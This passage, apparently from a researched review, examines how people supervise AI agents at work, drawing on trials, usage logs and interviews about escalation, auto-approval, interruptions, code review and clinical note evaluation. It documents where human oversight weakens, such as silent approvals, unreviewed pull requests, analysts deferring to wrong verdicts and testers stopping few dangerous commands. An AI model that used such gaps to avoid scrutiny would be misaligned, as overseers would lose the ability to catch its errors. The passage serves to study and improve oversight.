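Wang and colleagues infer that people can rescue a chat when the AI agent reaches its limits, but often take over too late when the customer is already annoyed. Workers who took over sent an average of 8.9 messages when the customer was frustrated and 10.0 when the escalation was technical. They also took the initiative less often with frustrated customers. Wang and colleagues suggest that workers put less effort into chats they think they cannot save. If these chats earned no quality bonus, workers also had little financial reason to try.

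Matching cannot establish that late intervention caused the poor ratings. The paired chats started out alike, but the software escalated frustrated customers only after their chats had gone badly, while many of the matched chats went well. A person also handled the whole of each matched chat, so the comparison doesn't show what would have happened if the agent had carried on, which could have been worse. Alibaba could have measured the effect of stepping in by randomly varying how early its software escalated similar chats.

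Escalation rules can miss dissatisfied customers, so a chat without an escalation is not necessarily a success. In the chats where neither the software nor the worker intervened, ratings were almost as far below those of matched chats as the frustrated customers' ratings were. The customers in these chats came back no more often than others, so Wang and colleagues think they disliked the agent's style rather than its solutions.

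The agent dates from 2024, and a current one would probably need people to step in less often. But the trials from 2025 and 2026 described below tested other kinds of work, so they cannot confirm this.

### A phishing agent and its vendor

*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) reports randomised trials of a Microsoft product that sorts emails staff have reported as possible phishing, meaning attempts to trick people into revealing passwords or sending money. Bono works for Microsoft, which has an interest in a good result.

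The trial had 167 external security analysts judge 25 emails each, with higher pay for speed and accuracy. The emails were real, but the analysts worked on a survey platform, not in live operations. The first group, of 52 analysts, saw the emails in random order, without the agent. The second, of 56, saw the agent's verdicts and reasons, with the emails it had classed as malicious at the top. The third, of 59, saw the emails in the same order as the second group but did not know that an agent was involved.

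In the headline result, analysts with the agent found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. This figure combines the trial data with an assumption that analysts skip every email the agent clears, which is how the product is meant to be used. Skipping those emails accounts for 83% of the gain.

The figure also assumes that the agent makes no mistakes. The agent had classified all 93 emails in the collection correctly, but only 11 were malicious. An agent that misses 24% of malicious emails would have about a 5% chance of catching all 11. Microsoft's larger samples suggest that the agent catches about 80%. If it does, and one in five of its alarms is false, the gain falls to 5.0 times. Analysts using the agent would then catch 70% of malicious emails, compared with 79% for those without it, though the difference was not statistically significant after adjustment for experience.

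Because the real agent had made no mistakes on these emails, Bono planted some. For each analyst, the agent wrongly cleared one malicious email and wrongly flagged one harmless email, with a plausible reason for each. Despite a notice that about 5% of the agent's "not malicious" verdicts were wrong, analysts who saw the verdicts missed 46% of the wrongly cleared emails, while those without the agent missed 17%. The verdicts made little difference to the wrongly flagged emails, which 54% of analysts with the agent and 48% of those without it judged malicious.

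Analysts caught 54% of the malicious emails that the agent had wrongly cleared. Bono concludes that people gain little by rechecking cleared emails, because they tend to agree with the agent. But if the agent misses 20 of 100 malicious emails, analysts would catch about 11 of those 20 by checking everything it clears, and none otherwise. Whether that is worth their time depends on the damage a missed email can do.

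A security team could also have analysts check a sample of cleared emails without seeing the agent's verdict. Mitchell and colleagues similarly suggest that people should judge a case before they see the agent's answer. The drawback is that analysts without the agent correctly cleared only 65% of harmless emails, compared with 86% for those who saw its verdicts.

### Tutors, recruiters and doctors

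*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (Google's LearnLM Team and Eedi, 2025) reports a trial with 165 pupils at five British secondary schools in May and June 2025. Pupils who got a maths question wrong received either a written hint or an online chat with a tutor. In some of the chats, Google's model drafted each message and one of 17 human tutors approved, edited or replaced it. The model was at most a simple agent, since it could not send messages itself.

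The tutors sent 74.4% of the model's 3,617 drafts unchanged. Most edits concerned pacing or tone, often because the model kept questioning a pupil who wanted to move on. Pupils whose tutors used the model correctly answered the first question on the next topic 66.2% of the time, compared with 60.7% for those with a human tutor alone. The 95% interval for the difference ran from 1.4 percentage points worse to 12.4 points better.

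Google and Eedi, which both have a stake in AI tutoring, report only five factual errors, or 0.1% of all drafts. But the tutors found these by reviewing the drafts they had changed, so the count leaves out any errors they approved, and 0.1% is a minimum.

In a much larger trial, reported in *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel randomly assigned 70,000 job applicants to an interview with a human recruiter or an AI voice agent. Human recruiters then evaluated the interviews and decided whom to hire. Applicants interviewed by the agent were 12% more likely to receive an offer. Recruiters took about twice as long to review notes from AI interviews as notes from human ones, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*. Technical faults disrupted about 7% of the AI interviews.

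Like Alibaba's trial, the tutoring and interview trials had no group in which the AI worked without people, so they measured how well the combination performed but not what the people contributed. In the tutoring trial, for example, the pupils might have done just as well with the AI's unedited drafts.

Supervision is closest in medicine, but the evidence there does not answer this question any better. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), a doctor watched all 100 conversations between patients and an AI as they happened, and rarely had to intervene. The study had no comparison group, and the patients knew that someone was watching. It also excluded pregnant patients, those who needed emergency care and those with mental health complaints.

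A trial that varied the supervision itself would be more useful. *Experimental Evidence of Agentic AI at Work*, a registration by researchers at Harvard Business School, describes an experiment on how the design and governance of agents affect quality and productivity in a large company. The experiment was scheduled to run for only eleven days in February 2026.

### When reviewers change

A short trial may not show how well people will supervise an agent after a year. Reviewers can learn which mistakes the agent tends to make, but they can also develop approval fatigue or start to trust it too much. At Eedi, tutors' average comfort with AI tools rose from 3.4 to 3.9 out of 5 within two months, and three of the five tutors interviewed said they had learned from the drafts.

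*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviews 274 randomised trials in which people made decisions with an algorithm's help. Only 51 measured whether the effect changed with repeated exposure to the algorithm. An AI tool did the search and the first reading, and one author corrected its results.

They separate four effects that a trial might measure. Suppose the refund shop checks how many claims its employees decide correctly in the sixth month of a trial, with these invented results:

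| Employee's history | Claims decided correctly |
|---|---|
| Never saw the agent's drafts | 80% |
| Sees drafts for the first time in month six | 88% |
| Has seen drafts since month one | 84% |
| Saw drafts for five months, then lost them | 76% |

The immediate effect, δ, is the gain from seeing drafts for the first time, here 88 − 80 = 8 points. The habituation effect, Δ, is the change from having used them all along, 84 − 88 = −4 points. Their sum is the global effect, τ = δ + Δ = 4 points. The skilling effect, λ, compares employees who have lost the drafts with those who never had them. Here it is 76 − 80 = −4 points, so the employees have become worse at deciding claims on their own.

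A trial that compared only employees who always had drafts with those who never did would measure the 4-point gain, but not the fading benefit or the loss of skill, which would matter when the agent was out of service.

Wang and Baiocchi propose a "stepped double wedge" design to measure all four effects. Some employees always see drafts, some never do, some start seeing them at staggered dates, and some begin with drafts and lose them at staggered dates. The shop assigns employees to these patterns at random, so from the second period on, it can compare all four histories at the same point in time. A trial with T periods has 2T patterns, so six monthly periods would require at least 12 employees, and many more for a precise result.

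It is simpler to show drafts on randomly chosen claims, but this gives a biased answer if exposure changes people. An employee who sees drafts on half of all claims gets only half the exposure that a full rollout would bring. In Wang and Baiocchi's model of growing trust, the long-run error in the estimated effect is

−(1 − p)(2μ − 1)β,

where p is the share of claims with drafts, μ is the share of drafts that are right, and β is how much full exposure raises the chance that an employee agrees with a draft. If p is 50%, μ is 90% and β is 20 percentage points, the trial understates the benefit by 8 points. Growing trust raises accuracy in this model because most drafts are right. But employees also approve more of the wrong drafts, so the catch rate falls while overall accuracy improves. A shop that worries about rare, expensive mistakes should therefore measure both.

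The stepped design needs a lot of people. In one set of simulations, with β at 20 points, it estimated the average global effect more accurately than the simpler design only when there were about 175 or more reviewers. With β at 5 points, it needed about 3,700. The median trial in the review had 89. A small organisation could not run such a trial alone, but it could plant known errors every month and see whether the share its employees catch changes.

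Agents also violate some of the design's assumptions. Wang and Baiocchi assume an algorithm that stays fixed and recommends a single decision, and they acknowledge that large language models don't meet either condition. The shop could freeze its agent during the trial, but might then learn how people supervise a version it is about to replace. Employees also talk to one another, so someone who has learned to distrust the drafts may influence colleagues who have never seen any. Randomising whole teams or sites would reduce this problem but require an even larger organisation.

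Alibaba was large enough, and its rollout created part of the comparison by accident. On 1 September 2024, the day after the trial ended, the company began giving the agent to all workers. For a short time, new supervisors worked alongside people with 17 days of practice. Comparing the two groups' results would have given an early estimate of the habituation effect.

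## How deployed agents are supervised: usage records, surveys and interviews

Few organisations can run a trial on Alibaba's scale, but many keep records of how people use agents, and researchers can ask those people how they supervise the agents. The records cover far more people than any experiment so far. They are useful for estimating how common a form of supervision is, but much less reliable for judging how well it works, because people chose how closely to watch their agents and nobody counted the mistakes they missed.

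### Fewer approvals and more interruptions

The largest set of records appears in Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026). At the time, Claude Code asked for permission before each action by default, but users could switch on full auto-approval. Among people who had signed up since 19 September 2025, those with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%.

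Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. People with around 10 sessions did so in 5% of turns, and more experienced people in about 9%. A turn runs from when the agent starts working to when it stops, and the median turn lasted about 45 seconds.

Anthropic interprets the two trends together as a change in how users supervise the agent. New users check each action beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. At the refund shop, this would mean moving from answering permission prompts to supervising the agent as it works.

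But experienced users may be checking less. Suppose the agent takes ten actions per turn. Over 100 turns, a user who approves every action by hand has to respond to 1,000 prompts, even if many responses are careless. A user with auto-approval who interrupts nine of the 100 turns has the same interruption rate whether they watched the other 91 closely or not at all.

Users' reasons for interrupting partly explain what the interruption rate measures. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical context or a correction. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to carry on alone. If these shares hold for experienced users, those users correct or inform the agent in roughly 3% of turns. Whether that is enough depends on how many turns go wrong, since a 3% rate would be impressive if only 3% did but worrying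 if 30% did.

Anthropic offers two other explanations for the trends. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. And because the agent asked for approval by default, some of the rise in auto-approval may reflect people finding the setting. There is also a selection effect, because completing 750 sessions between September and February required about five a day. The most experienced group therefore contains only very heavy users, who may have trusted the agent from the beginning. It would help to follow the same people from their first session onwards. It would also help to look at interruptions in auto-approved sessions alone, since the extra interruptions could have come from sessions with manual approval.

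Among Anthropic's own staff, by contrast, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic sees this as people rightly giving a better agent more freedom. That is plausible, but Anthropic treats more interruptions among customers as an equally good sign. The number of interventions is hard to interpret as a measure of oversight if a rise and a fall can both count as good signs.

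The agent can also escalate by stopping on its own to ask a question. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and in 11% of stops it asked for approval or confirmation before acting. Anthropic concedes that the agent may not be stopping at the right moments, and an agent that has confidently misread the returns policy has no reason to ask about it.

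### What a million tool calls leave out

Anthropic also studied agents that other companies build on its models. It cannot link these agents' requests into whole sessions, so it took a random sample of 998,481 individual tool calls and had Claude label each one from its context. About 80% of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. In 73% of the calls, a person appeared to be involved in some way. Only 0.8% of the actions seemed irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

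People were involved in 67% of calls on the most complex tasks, compared with 87% on the simplest. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and that complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users. It can't test the second explanation because it doesn't know how experienced these users are.

The labels can overstate or understate human involvement. When Anthropic checked them, Claude was nearly always right when it labelled a call as having no person involved, but it sometimes reported a person where there was none, for example when the agent was analysing a message that somebody had written earlier. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as upper limits. But a customer's staff might review the agent's work later in systems that Anthropic cannot see, and the labels would miss this. Privacy rules prevented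 the researchers from reading the underlying data. A person who was "involved in some way" did not necessarily examine the action.

Counting tool calls gives more weight to agents that make many of them. If a coding agent makes 200 calls to fix a bug and a refund agent makes five to settle a claim, the bug counts forty times as much as the refund. Software engineering made up nearly half of the sample, while customer service, finance and e-commerce each made up no more than a few per cent. Some calls were not real work, and Anthropic believes many of the riskiest-looking calls were security tests.

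An average over all calls is also a poor guide to the few that matter most. About 8,000 actions in this sample (0.8%) were irreversible. If people were involved in these as often as in the rest, about 2,200 went ahead without human involvement. The true number could be far lower if companies reserve their staff's attention for such actions, or far higher if irreversible actions are common in fully automated systems.

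All of this comes from one provider's customers between late 2025 and early 2026. Companies that use other models may supervise their agents differently. Claude Code's defaults have also changed since then, so the 20% and 40% figures no longer describe how a typical new session starts.

Anthropic concludes that regulators should not require people to approve every action an agent takes, and should ask instead whether people can monitor the agent and intervene. Its later experiment, in which testers stopped only 13.6% of dangerous commands, supports the advice against requiring approval. The case for monitoring is weaker, because the usage records do not show that people who monitor an agent catch more problems than people who approve its actions. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in this advice, since it sells an agent that is more convenient without approval prompts.

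### What the builders of agents report

For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams that build agents and collected 306 survey responses from agent builders between April and November 2025. Of the survey responses, 86 concerned systems in production or pilot use. Builders reported that in 68% of these systems, the agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and in 47% it took fewer than five. People evaluated the agent's work in 74% of the systems.

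All 47 survey questions were optional, so these percentages are based on fewer answers than the headline numbers suggest. Sixty respondents answered the question about steps, and 31 answered the one about evaluation. Even if the respondents' systems had been a random sample of all such systems, the true shares could plausibly lie anywhere from 56% to 79% for steps and from 57% to 86% for evaluation.

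The paper's summary describes the 74% as depending "primarily" on human evaluation, but the survey question can't establish that. Respondents could tick several methods, and 52% ticked a language model as judge and 42% ticked fixed rules. The answers show that people help evaluate about three-quarters of these systems, but not how much of the evaluation they do or which method's result is final.

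Ten steps may also be less restrictive than it sounds. The refund agent could settle a simple claim in fewer steps, so a person might intervene only after the shop had paid.

Sixteen of the 20 teams interviewed kept control by fixing the overall sequence of tasks in advance and leaving the agent to carry out each part. Some agents had read-only access, so an agent investigating a fault could write a report but an engineer had to make the repair. Other teams ran the agent in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the system, and checked its changes before applying them. Others gave the agent only the access rights of the person using it. Every team that used a model to judge answers also used human reviewers. In two cases, the judge sent low-confidence answers to experts, who also checked a random share of the high-confidence ones. A shop could use the same arrangement with almost no changes.

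Fifteen of the 20 teams had no benchmark for their agent, and many worked on tasks where errors take a long time to surface. One agent handled insurance approvals, and its developers learned of mistakes only through financial losses or delays for patients. Pan and colleagues think these conditions may explain why teams relied on people to evaluate agents. If so, the practice is common because reference answers are scarce, which practitioners also complained about in NIST's workshops, and its popularity doesn't show that people evaluate agents well.

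The sample makes it even harder to infer what works. Pan and colleagues recruited people through their professional networks, a conference, a meetup and an online course, and they limited their main analysis to agents that had at least reached a pilot, so teams whose agents failed earlier are missing. If those teams also limited the number of steps and had people evaluate the results, these practices do not explain why the other agents survived. To find out, researchers would need to compare successful and abandoned projects, or at least the error rates of agents with different step limits.

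The answers are also self-reports by developers, who know how they designed a system but may not know how its reviewers work in practice. Only 39% had compared their agent with existing software or with people doing the same work. Reliability was their most common top concern, chosen by 38%, while only 3% chose governance.

### How developers check an agent's work

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu of Microsoft interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. Twelve of the developers also worked at Microsoft. Nearly all 17 used coding agents several times a week, and 13 had been programming for at least seven years. The researchers asked what the developers did before, during and after an agent's work, and sorted the answers into four kinds of oversight.

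| Kind of oversight | What developers did | What made it hard |
|---|---|---|
| Control in advance | Listed things the agent must never delete; kept a file of standing instructions | Many felt they had little control over what the agent then did |
| Planning with the agent | Drafted and corrected a plan; split the job into small, testable parts | They could not tell in advance how much detail the agent needed |
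| Monitoring during the work | Glanced at logs; stopped the agent if it ran unusually long | An agent that had gone wrong was hard to put right without starting again |
| Review afterwards | Read the changed code; ran tests; asked another model to judge it | They had not written the code, and had to review it again after each correction |

The developers talked most about reviewing finished work and rarely monitored the agent live. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest that live monitoring was rare because the developers gave the agent small tasks, which finished quickly. The developers had put much of their effort into the plan, hoping to have less to repair later.

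They took shortcuts to get through the reviewing. Some checked the agent's plan and assumed that the agent had followed it, some accepted code because it passed its tests, and some skimmed the output or the agent's own summary for anything that looked odd. They tended to trust the agent when they worked with an unfamiliar programming language or library, because they had no means of judging it. One of them had released a feature in Go, a language they had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and finding that the code "looked legit".

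Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations to systems that produce more than anyone can read. That explains the behaviour well, but some shortcuts are riskier than others. Passing tests are useful evidence if somebody has checked that the tests cover the requirements, as several developers insisted. Without that check, passing tests can hide the kind of defect that Dissanayake and colleagues planted. Trusting the agent with unfamiliar work seems worse, because developers stop checking where they are least able to notice a mistake by accident. One developer gave two agents the same task and felt more confident when they agreed. Agreement helps only if the agents tend to make different mistakes, which is doubtful if they run on the same model or read the same faulty document.

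Developers also checked an agent's work more closely when more was at stake. One approved every line of code that would join a larger system, because colleagues would ask how it worked. Another was happy to let the agent "run wild" on a prototype. A shop that uses an agent to handle refunds could sensibly check a new type of refund more closely than a change to the wording of a greeting.

Interviews can reveal practices that nobody thought to log, but interviews with 17 people cannot show how common those practices are. Dhanorkar and colleagues chose heavy users at well-resourced firms because they assumed others would struggle more. The agents have also improved since the summer of 2025, and developers now give them longer jobs. Quick glances and small tasks may no longer be enough to supervise that work.

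### When the work outgrows the reviewers

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies how code review changed at one company as agents took over most of the coding. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told developers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured in pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to the code that a colleague can read and comment on before it is added. The study covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI.

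The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its level in early 2025, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times its level, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to review. The typical pull request also grew, from 35 changed lines to 61.

| Pull requests with | Before the rise | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A person's review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
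| A person's approval without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| A review by an automatic tool | 19% | 84% |

Between early 2025 and April 2026, the number of pull requests that people reviewed more than doubled, but the number that no person reviewed grew ninefold. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, people reviewed about 89 and did not review 11. By April 2026, there were 310, of which people reviewed about 211 and did not review 99. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month and approved the additional ones without comment.

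The logs do not record how carefully, if at all, anyone read the code before a silent approval. Silent approvals doubled while the number of comments stayed flat, which makes rushed reading more likely, unless the code had also become much better.

Despite this, He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. The automatic reviewers may have caught what people no longer looked for. It may also be that the comments people used to write had prevented few serious defects, or that new defects had not yet been found. He and colleagues warn that their measures miss outages and code that is hard to maintain, and that they cannot rule out some loss of quality.

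Among pull requests from the same author in the same month, those written by AI were no less likely than others to get a human review. They received about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer to be merged after the first human review. Human review decreased for both groups, partly because the company began sending some pull requests through automatic review and approval, but reviewers do not seem to have read AI's work less carefully than their colleagues' work.

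He and colleagues describe the trends in review without estimating AI's effect on them. The company pushed AI unusually hard and set no limit on spending, so other firms may see smaller changes. But the amount of work per reviewer would still rise anywhere that output grows faster than the number of people able to check it.

In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 77.8% of 239 survey respondents reported having more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common, although only 57.7% called the increase moderate or significant. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests made by people together with AI in open-source projects closed without an explicit review. Contributions from people with little ownership of the code got through faster and with less scrutiny than those of core members, whereas one would expect a careful project to scrutinize them more.

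*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looked at public AI projects run by 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI, and this hardly changed over time. For pull requests with traces of AI, the rate was typically about eight percentage points lower. Weighting the figures by contributor removes the gap, so a small number of very productive people probably account for it. Among contributors whom the paper calls "fleet operators", the review rate fell below 30%. But it had been only about 50% in early 2024, before the paper's methods detected any AI-written pull requests, so agents seem to have widened an existing difference between these people and other contributors.

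Developers have responded by using AI for review too. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of respondents used it to understand a pull request or guide their review. Between 39% and 46% used it to draft comments that a person then handled, and between 13% and 23% let it comment by itself. Some also used it to decide what to read first, including 25% who used it to choose between changes within a pull request. Like the shop's escalation check, using AI to set the reading order can keep a defect from the person who might have caught it.

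### Managing agents as part of the job

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 Anthropic's agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. Even non-technical employees would need half the working week to read everything their agents produced. The study draws on staff records, agent logs, calendars, messages and conversations with 17 employees, according to *The Agent Workforce Kit* (Dominguez, 2026).

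Employees responded with what Wilmers and colleagues call "meta-work", such as monitoring chains of agents and building tools that make the agents' work visible. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the share of employees' interactive sessions devoted to managing agents rose from 10% to 22%. In the same sessions, an agent was waiting for a person 80% of the elapsed time.

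Neither figure measures how long people spend checking. The 22% is a share of sessions, which may vary in length, and it includes building tools as well as watching agents. The 80% counts the agent's waiting, during which an employee may have been reviewing other agents' work, in a meeting or at lunch. A waiting agent does little harm, but an employee who hurries an approval because five agents are waiting may let a serious mistake through. The figures fit Wilmers and colleagues' conclusion that human attention limits what the agents can produce, but they do not show whether the extra supervision catches more errors.

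Anthropic is an extreme case, since it builds the agents and encourages staff to use them for almost everything. But its customers also use them heavily, with Claude Code users averaging 20 hours a week according to another Anthropic study. If supervision grows at other companies as it has at Anthropic, estimates of the time agents save should be net of the time people spend managing them. For example, if a refund agent takes over the work of three employees but one of them has to maintain its dashboards and read its logs, it frees only two employees for other work.

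### Where the records and the practitioners disagree

Several of these sources put human involvement at around 70%, but the agreement is largely a coincidence, because they count different things.

| Source | What it counts | What qualifies as involvement | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, other companies' agents | Tool calls | Any sign of a person in the loop | 73% |
| Pan and colleagues | Agent systems | People are among the methods of evaluation | 74% |
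| He and colleagues, April 2026 | Pull requests at one company | At least one review by a person | 68% |
| He and colleagues, April 2026 | The same pull requests | A person's review with a written comment | 21% |

The last two rows describe the same work. A manager at that company could truthfully say in a survey that people evaluate what its agents produce, even though a third of the changes had no human review and most of the reviews contained no comment. Surveys like Pan and colleagues' are therefore likely to make supervision look more thorough than logs do. The shop would face the same problem if it asked employees whether they check refunds, because an employee who opens each request and approves it within two seconds could honestly say yes.

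The sources conflict more directly on live monitoring. Anthropic infers from the rise in interruptions that experienced users actively watch their agents, but the experienced developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed said they rarely did. The interviews came first and covered smaller tasks, so habits may have changed in between. Both accounts could also be true if people interrupt without watching closely. The developers said they noticed trouble when an agent took unusually long, and about one in six interruptions in Anthropic's data happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Users can notice these problems with little attention, so a high interruption rate is not evidence that they watch closely enough to catch an error such as an agent opening the wrong customer's order.

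Practitioners' accounts and usage logs also differ on how long agents work alone. The builders in Pan and colleagues' study mostly kept their agents to a few steps, whereas Anthropic found that the longest 0.1% of Claude Code turns had grown from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. Much of the difference arises because these findings describe opposite ends of the range, since the median Claude Code turn stayed below a minute. The builders were also designing agents for other people, often employees or customers who could not repair a mistake, while a developer can usually undo a bad change to a file. A refund agent is more like the builders' systems, so the freedom developers give coding agents is a poor precedent for it.

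Companies could learn more from their existing logs by linking them to results. He and colleagues came closest to this when they compared review with later reversals and bug fixes. A shop could similarly record how long each approval took and whether the refund later turned out to be wrong. A simple comparison could still mislead, because careful employees tend to spend longer on doubtful claims, so slow approvals might be associated with more wrong refunds. The shop would have to compare similar claims, or randomly choose which ones get a second look.

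## Before-and-after studies of agents evaluated in use

An organisation that links its agent's logs to results can measure the agent's performance, change something, and measure again. This is cheaper than a randomised trial because it needs no second group of staff or customers. But other things usually change between the two measurements, and the comparison cannot separate their effects from those of the change being tested. A study of Hyperscribe, an agent that listens to medical visits and updates the patient's electronic record, shows how much this method can reveal and what it leaves open.

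### How Hyperscribe's developers test and release it

Hyperscribe, a product of the medical records company Canvas Medical, processes each visit in short stretches of audio. It transcribes the speech, labels each speaker, picks out instructions such as a change of medication, fills in the details and turns them into commands the record system can carry out. It logs every stage, so a developer who finds a wrong diagnosis can see whether the mistake began in the choice of instruction, the details or the final command.

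*End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) describes a cycle that draws on scores against clinicians' criteria, comments from clinicians who use the agent, technical monitoring and cost tracking. Any of these can prompt a change. Before releasing a new version, developers must run it on 823 stored cases and compare its scores with those of earlier versions.

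Of the 823 cases, 736 came from real visits by 168 patients and 87 were synthetic. For each case, two clinicians separately compared three to five of Hyperscribe's notes, picked the best and the worst, and wrote a rubric, a weighted list of what a good note should contain. A language model marks each new note against the rubric. The score is Σwᵢsᵢ/Σwᵢ, where wᵢ is the weight of criterion i and sᵢ is how fully the note meets it, from 0 to 1.

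The developers accepted a rubric only if the model scored the note the clinician judged best above the one judged worst in all three rounds of marking. Twenty clinicians drafted 5,797 rubrics, of which 3,060 passed, and the developers used 1,646 of these, two per case. This rule ensures that the scores reflect at least one judgement by the rubric's author. But nearly half the drafts failed, and those that passed may favour qualities that are easy to put into words. Clinicians found treatment plans especially hard to capture.

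Technical monitoring covers speed and failed steps. Processing a segment of audio took a median of 8.1 seconds. In the tests, 6.6% of attempts to write a note hit an error, and automatic retries reduced the share that failed outright to about 0.4%. These rates cover only failures to produce a note, so a complete but wrong note counts as a success.

### From a complaint to a repair

One clinician reported that a note was nearly perfect, except that the patient had described her father's psychiatric problems and the note recorded them as hers. Eight of the 107 comments in the study concerned speech attributed to the wrong person. The developers traced the fault to the stage that turns the transcript into instructions, where the prompt was vague about who was speaking. They rewrote the prompt to distinguish patients, clinicians and family members, and switched to a speech-to-text service that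 told voices apart better. Such complaints then fell to two.

This is good evidence that the cycle can turn a complaint into a specific repair, but much weaker evidence that the repair worked. Of the eight complaints, presumably six came before the repair and two after. If the first period lasted two months and the second lasted one, the rate fell only from three a month to two, which could easily be chance. The developers also made the two changes together, so nobody can tell which one helped.

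The release gate could test the new prompt but not the new speech service, because its cases begin with a transcript that already names the speakers. To test the service, the developers would need recordings in which they knew who had said each sentence.

Complaints may also miss most errors of this kind. Clinicians who wrote the rubrics described many cases of the agent recording a clinician's personal anecdote as the patient's history. If a busy clinician doesn't notice such a mistake, it will go unreported and stay in the record.

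Comments revealed problems that stored cases could not. For example, clinicians complained that they had to resume a paused recording before they could stop it, and the developers redesigned the controls.

### Why the score rose

The median score rose from 84% to about 95% over seven versions, nearly all of it in one step.

| Version | Main change | Median score | A quarter of notes scored below |
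|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Starting point | 84.0% | 54.2% |
| 2 | Prompts and guardrails | 83.9% | 50.7% |
| 3 | Format of structured data | 83.6% | 50.0% |
| 4 | Detecting instructions section by section | 83.3% | 58.5% |
| 5 | Latest foundation models | 94.7% | 81.0% |
| 6 | Cheaper models for simple steps | 94.8% | 81.0% |
| 7 | Shorter prompts | 94.3% | 80.0% |

The jump coincided with new foundation models, the general-purpose language models from OpenAI and Anthropic on which Hyperscribe runs. Shah and colleagues think the new models contributed more than the changes to prompts and data formats. A developer might have got much of the same gain by installing the new models without collecting any comments.

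The earlier changes may have helped even though scores stayed flat across the first four versions. Version 4 may have improved the worst notes, since its lower quartile rose by 8.5 points. The rubrics are also weakest at capturing overly brief treatment plans, which were among the most common complaints. Shah and colleagues report that such complaints almost disappeared after a November release, which could reflect a real improvement that the scores missed.

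The developers could have isolated the new models' effect by running version 1 with them and no other changes. A score near 95% would have meant that the models explained almost the whole gain, while a score near 84% would have meant that they helped only in combination with the developers' other work.

There were also some very poor notes, despite the median of 95%. The standard deviation in version 5 was still about 28 percentage points, roughly what it would be if one note in ten scored zero and the rest scored 95%. The true distribution is probably less extreme, but a sizeable minority of notes must have scored badly, and those are the most likely to mislead the next doctor.

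The gate was probably most useful for version 6, which moved simple steps to smaller models. This cut the estimated running cost by 20–30%, and the scores on a fixed set of cases gave the developers reason to think that quality had held.

However, small declines may become harder to detect as the agent improves. A companion paper, *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026), compared how pairs of clinicians' rubrics ranked the same notes, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. Median agreement was 0.47–0.57 for the first four versions but 0.38–0.43 for the last three, when many notes scored close to the maximum. The developers do not report a pass mark for the gate or any version that it stopped.

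### What the comments measure

Between September and December 2025, error reports fell from 78.6% of clinicians' comments to 30.0%, while positive comments rose from 14.3% to 45.0%. Shah and colleagues take this as evidence that the cycle works.

These are shares of comments, though, so they can fall even if errors do not. The published percentages are consistent with 14 comments in September and 40 in December, which would mean that error reports rose from 11 to 12. They are equally consistent with 28 comments in September and 20 in December, which would mean that error reports fell from 22 to 6. Calculating a failure rate would require both the actual number of error reports and the number of visits in each month. Clinicians may also stop reporting a fault after reporting it once, and the early adopters who commented may be unusually keen users.

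Problems also count equally whatever their severity, so a complaint about a stop button counts as much as one patient's data appearing in another's record. Shah and colleagues list the data error as an example of a problem that needs longer investigation.

The study did not measure patient outcomes. Its rubrics assess whether a note faithfully records the visit, not whether the clinician's decisions were sound. Canvas Medical funded the work. Four of the nine authors were its employees or contractors, and the other five were among the clinician evaluators.

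### What the cycle cost

The clinicians spent 919 hours on the rubrics over five months, including training. At the $100 an hour that Shah and colleagues assume in the companion paper, that comes to about $92,000. For each version, generating and marking roughly 8,200 notes then cost about $3,600 in computing.

The clinicians' time averages 131 hours per version across the seven versions. Testing more versions lowers this average because the same rubrics can be reused, but only while the stored cases resemble current visits. New specialties or new documentation rules would require new rubrics.

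A language model wrote rubrics for about two cents each, compared with $29.50 for a clinician's. For the last three versions, the model's rubrics agreed with a clinician's about as well as another clinician's did. Using the model would make adding cases much cheaper, though agreement between two clinicians was itself modest. The refund shop could probably spend less on experts, since it is usually easier to tell whether a refund matched the policy than whether a medical note is good.

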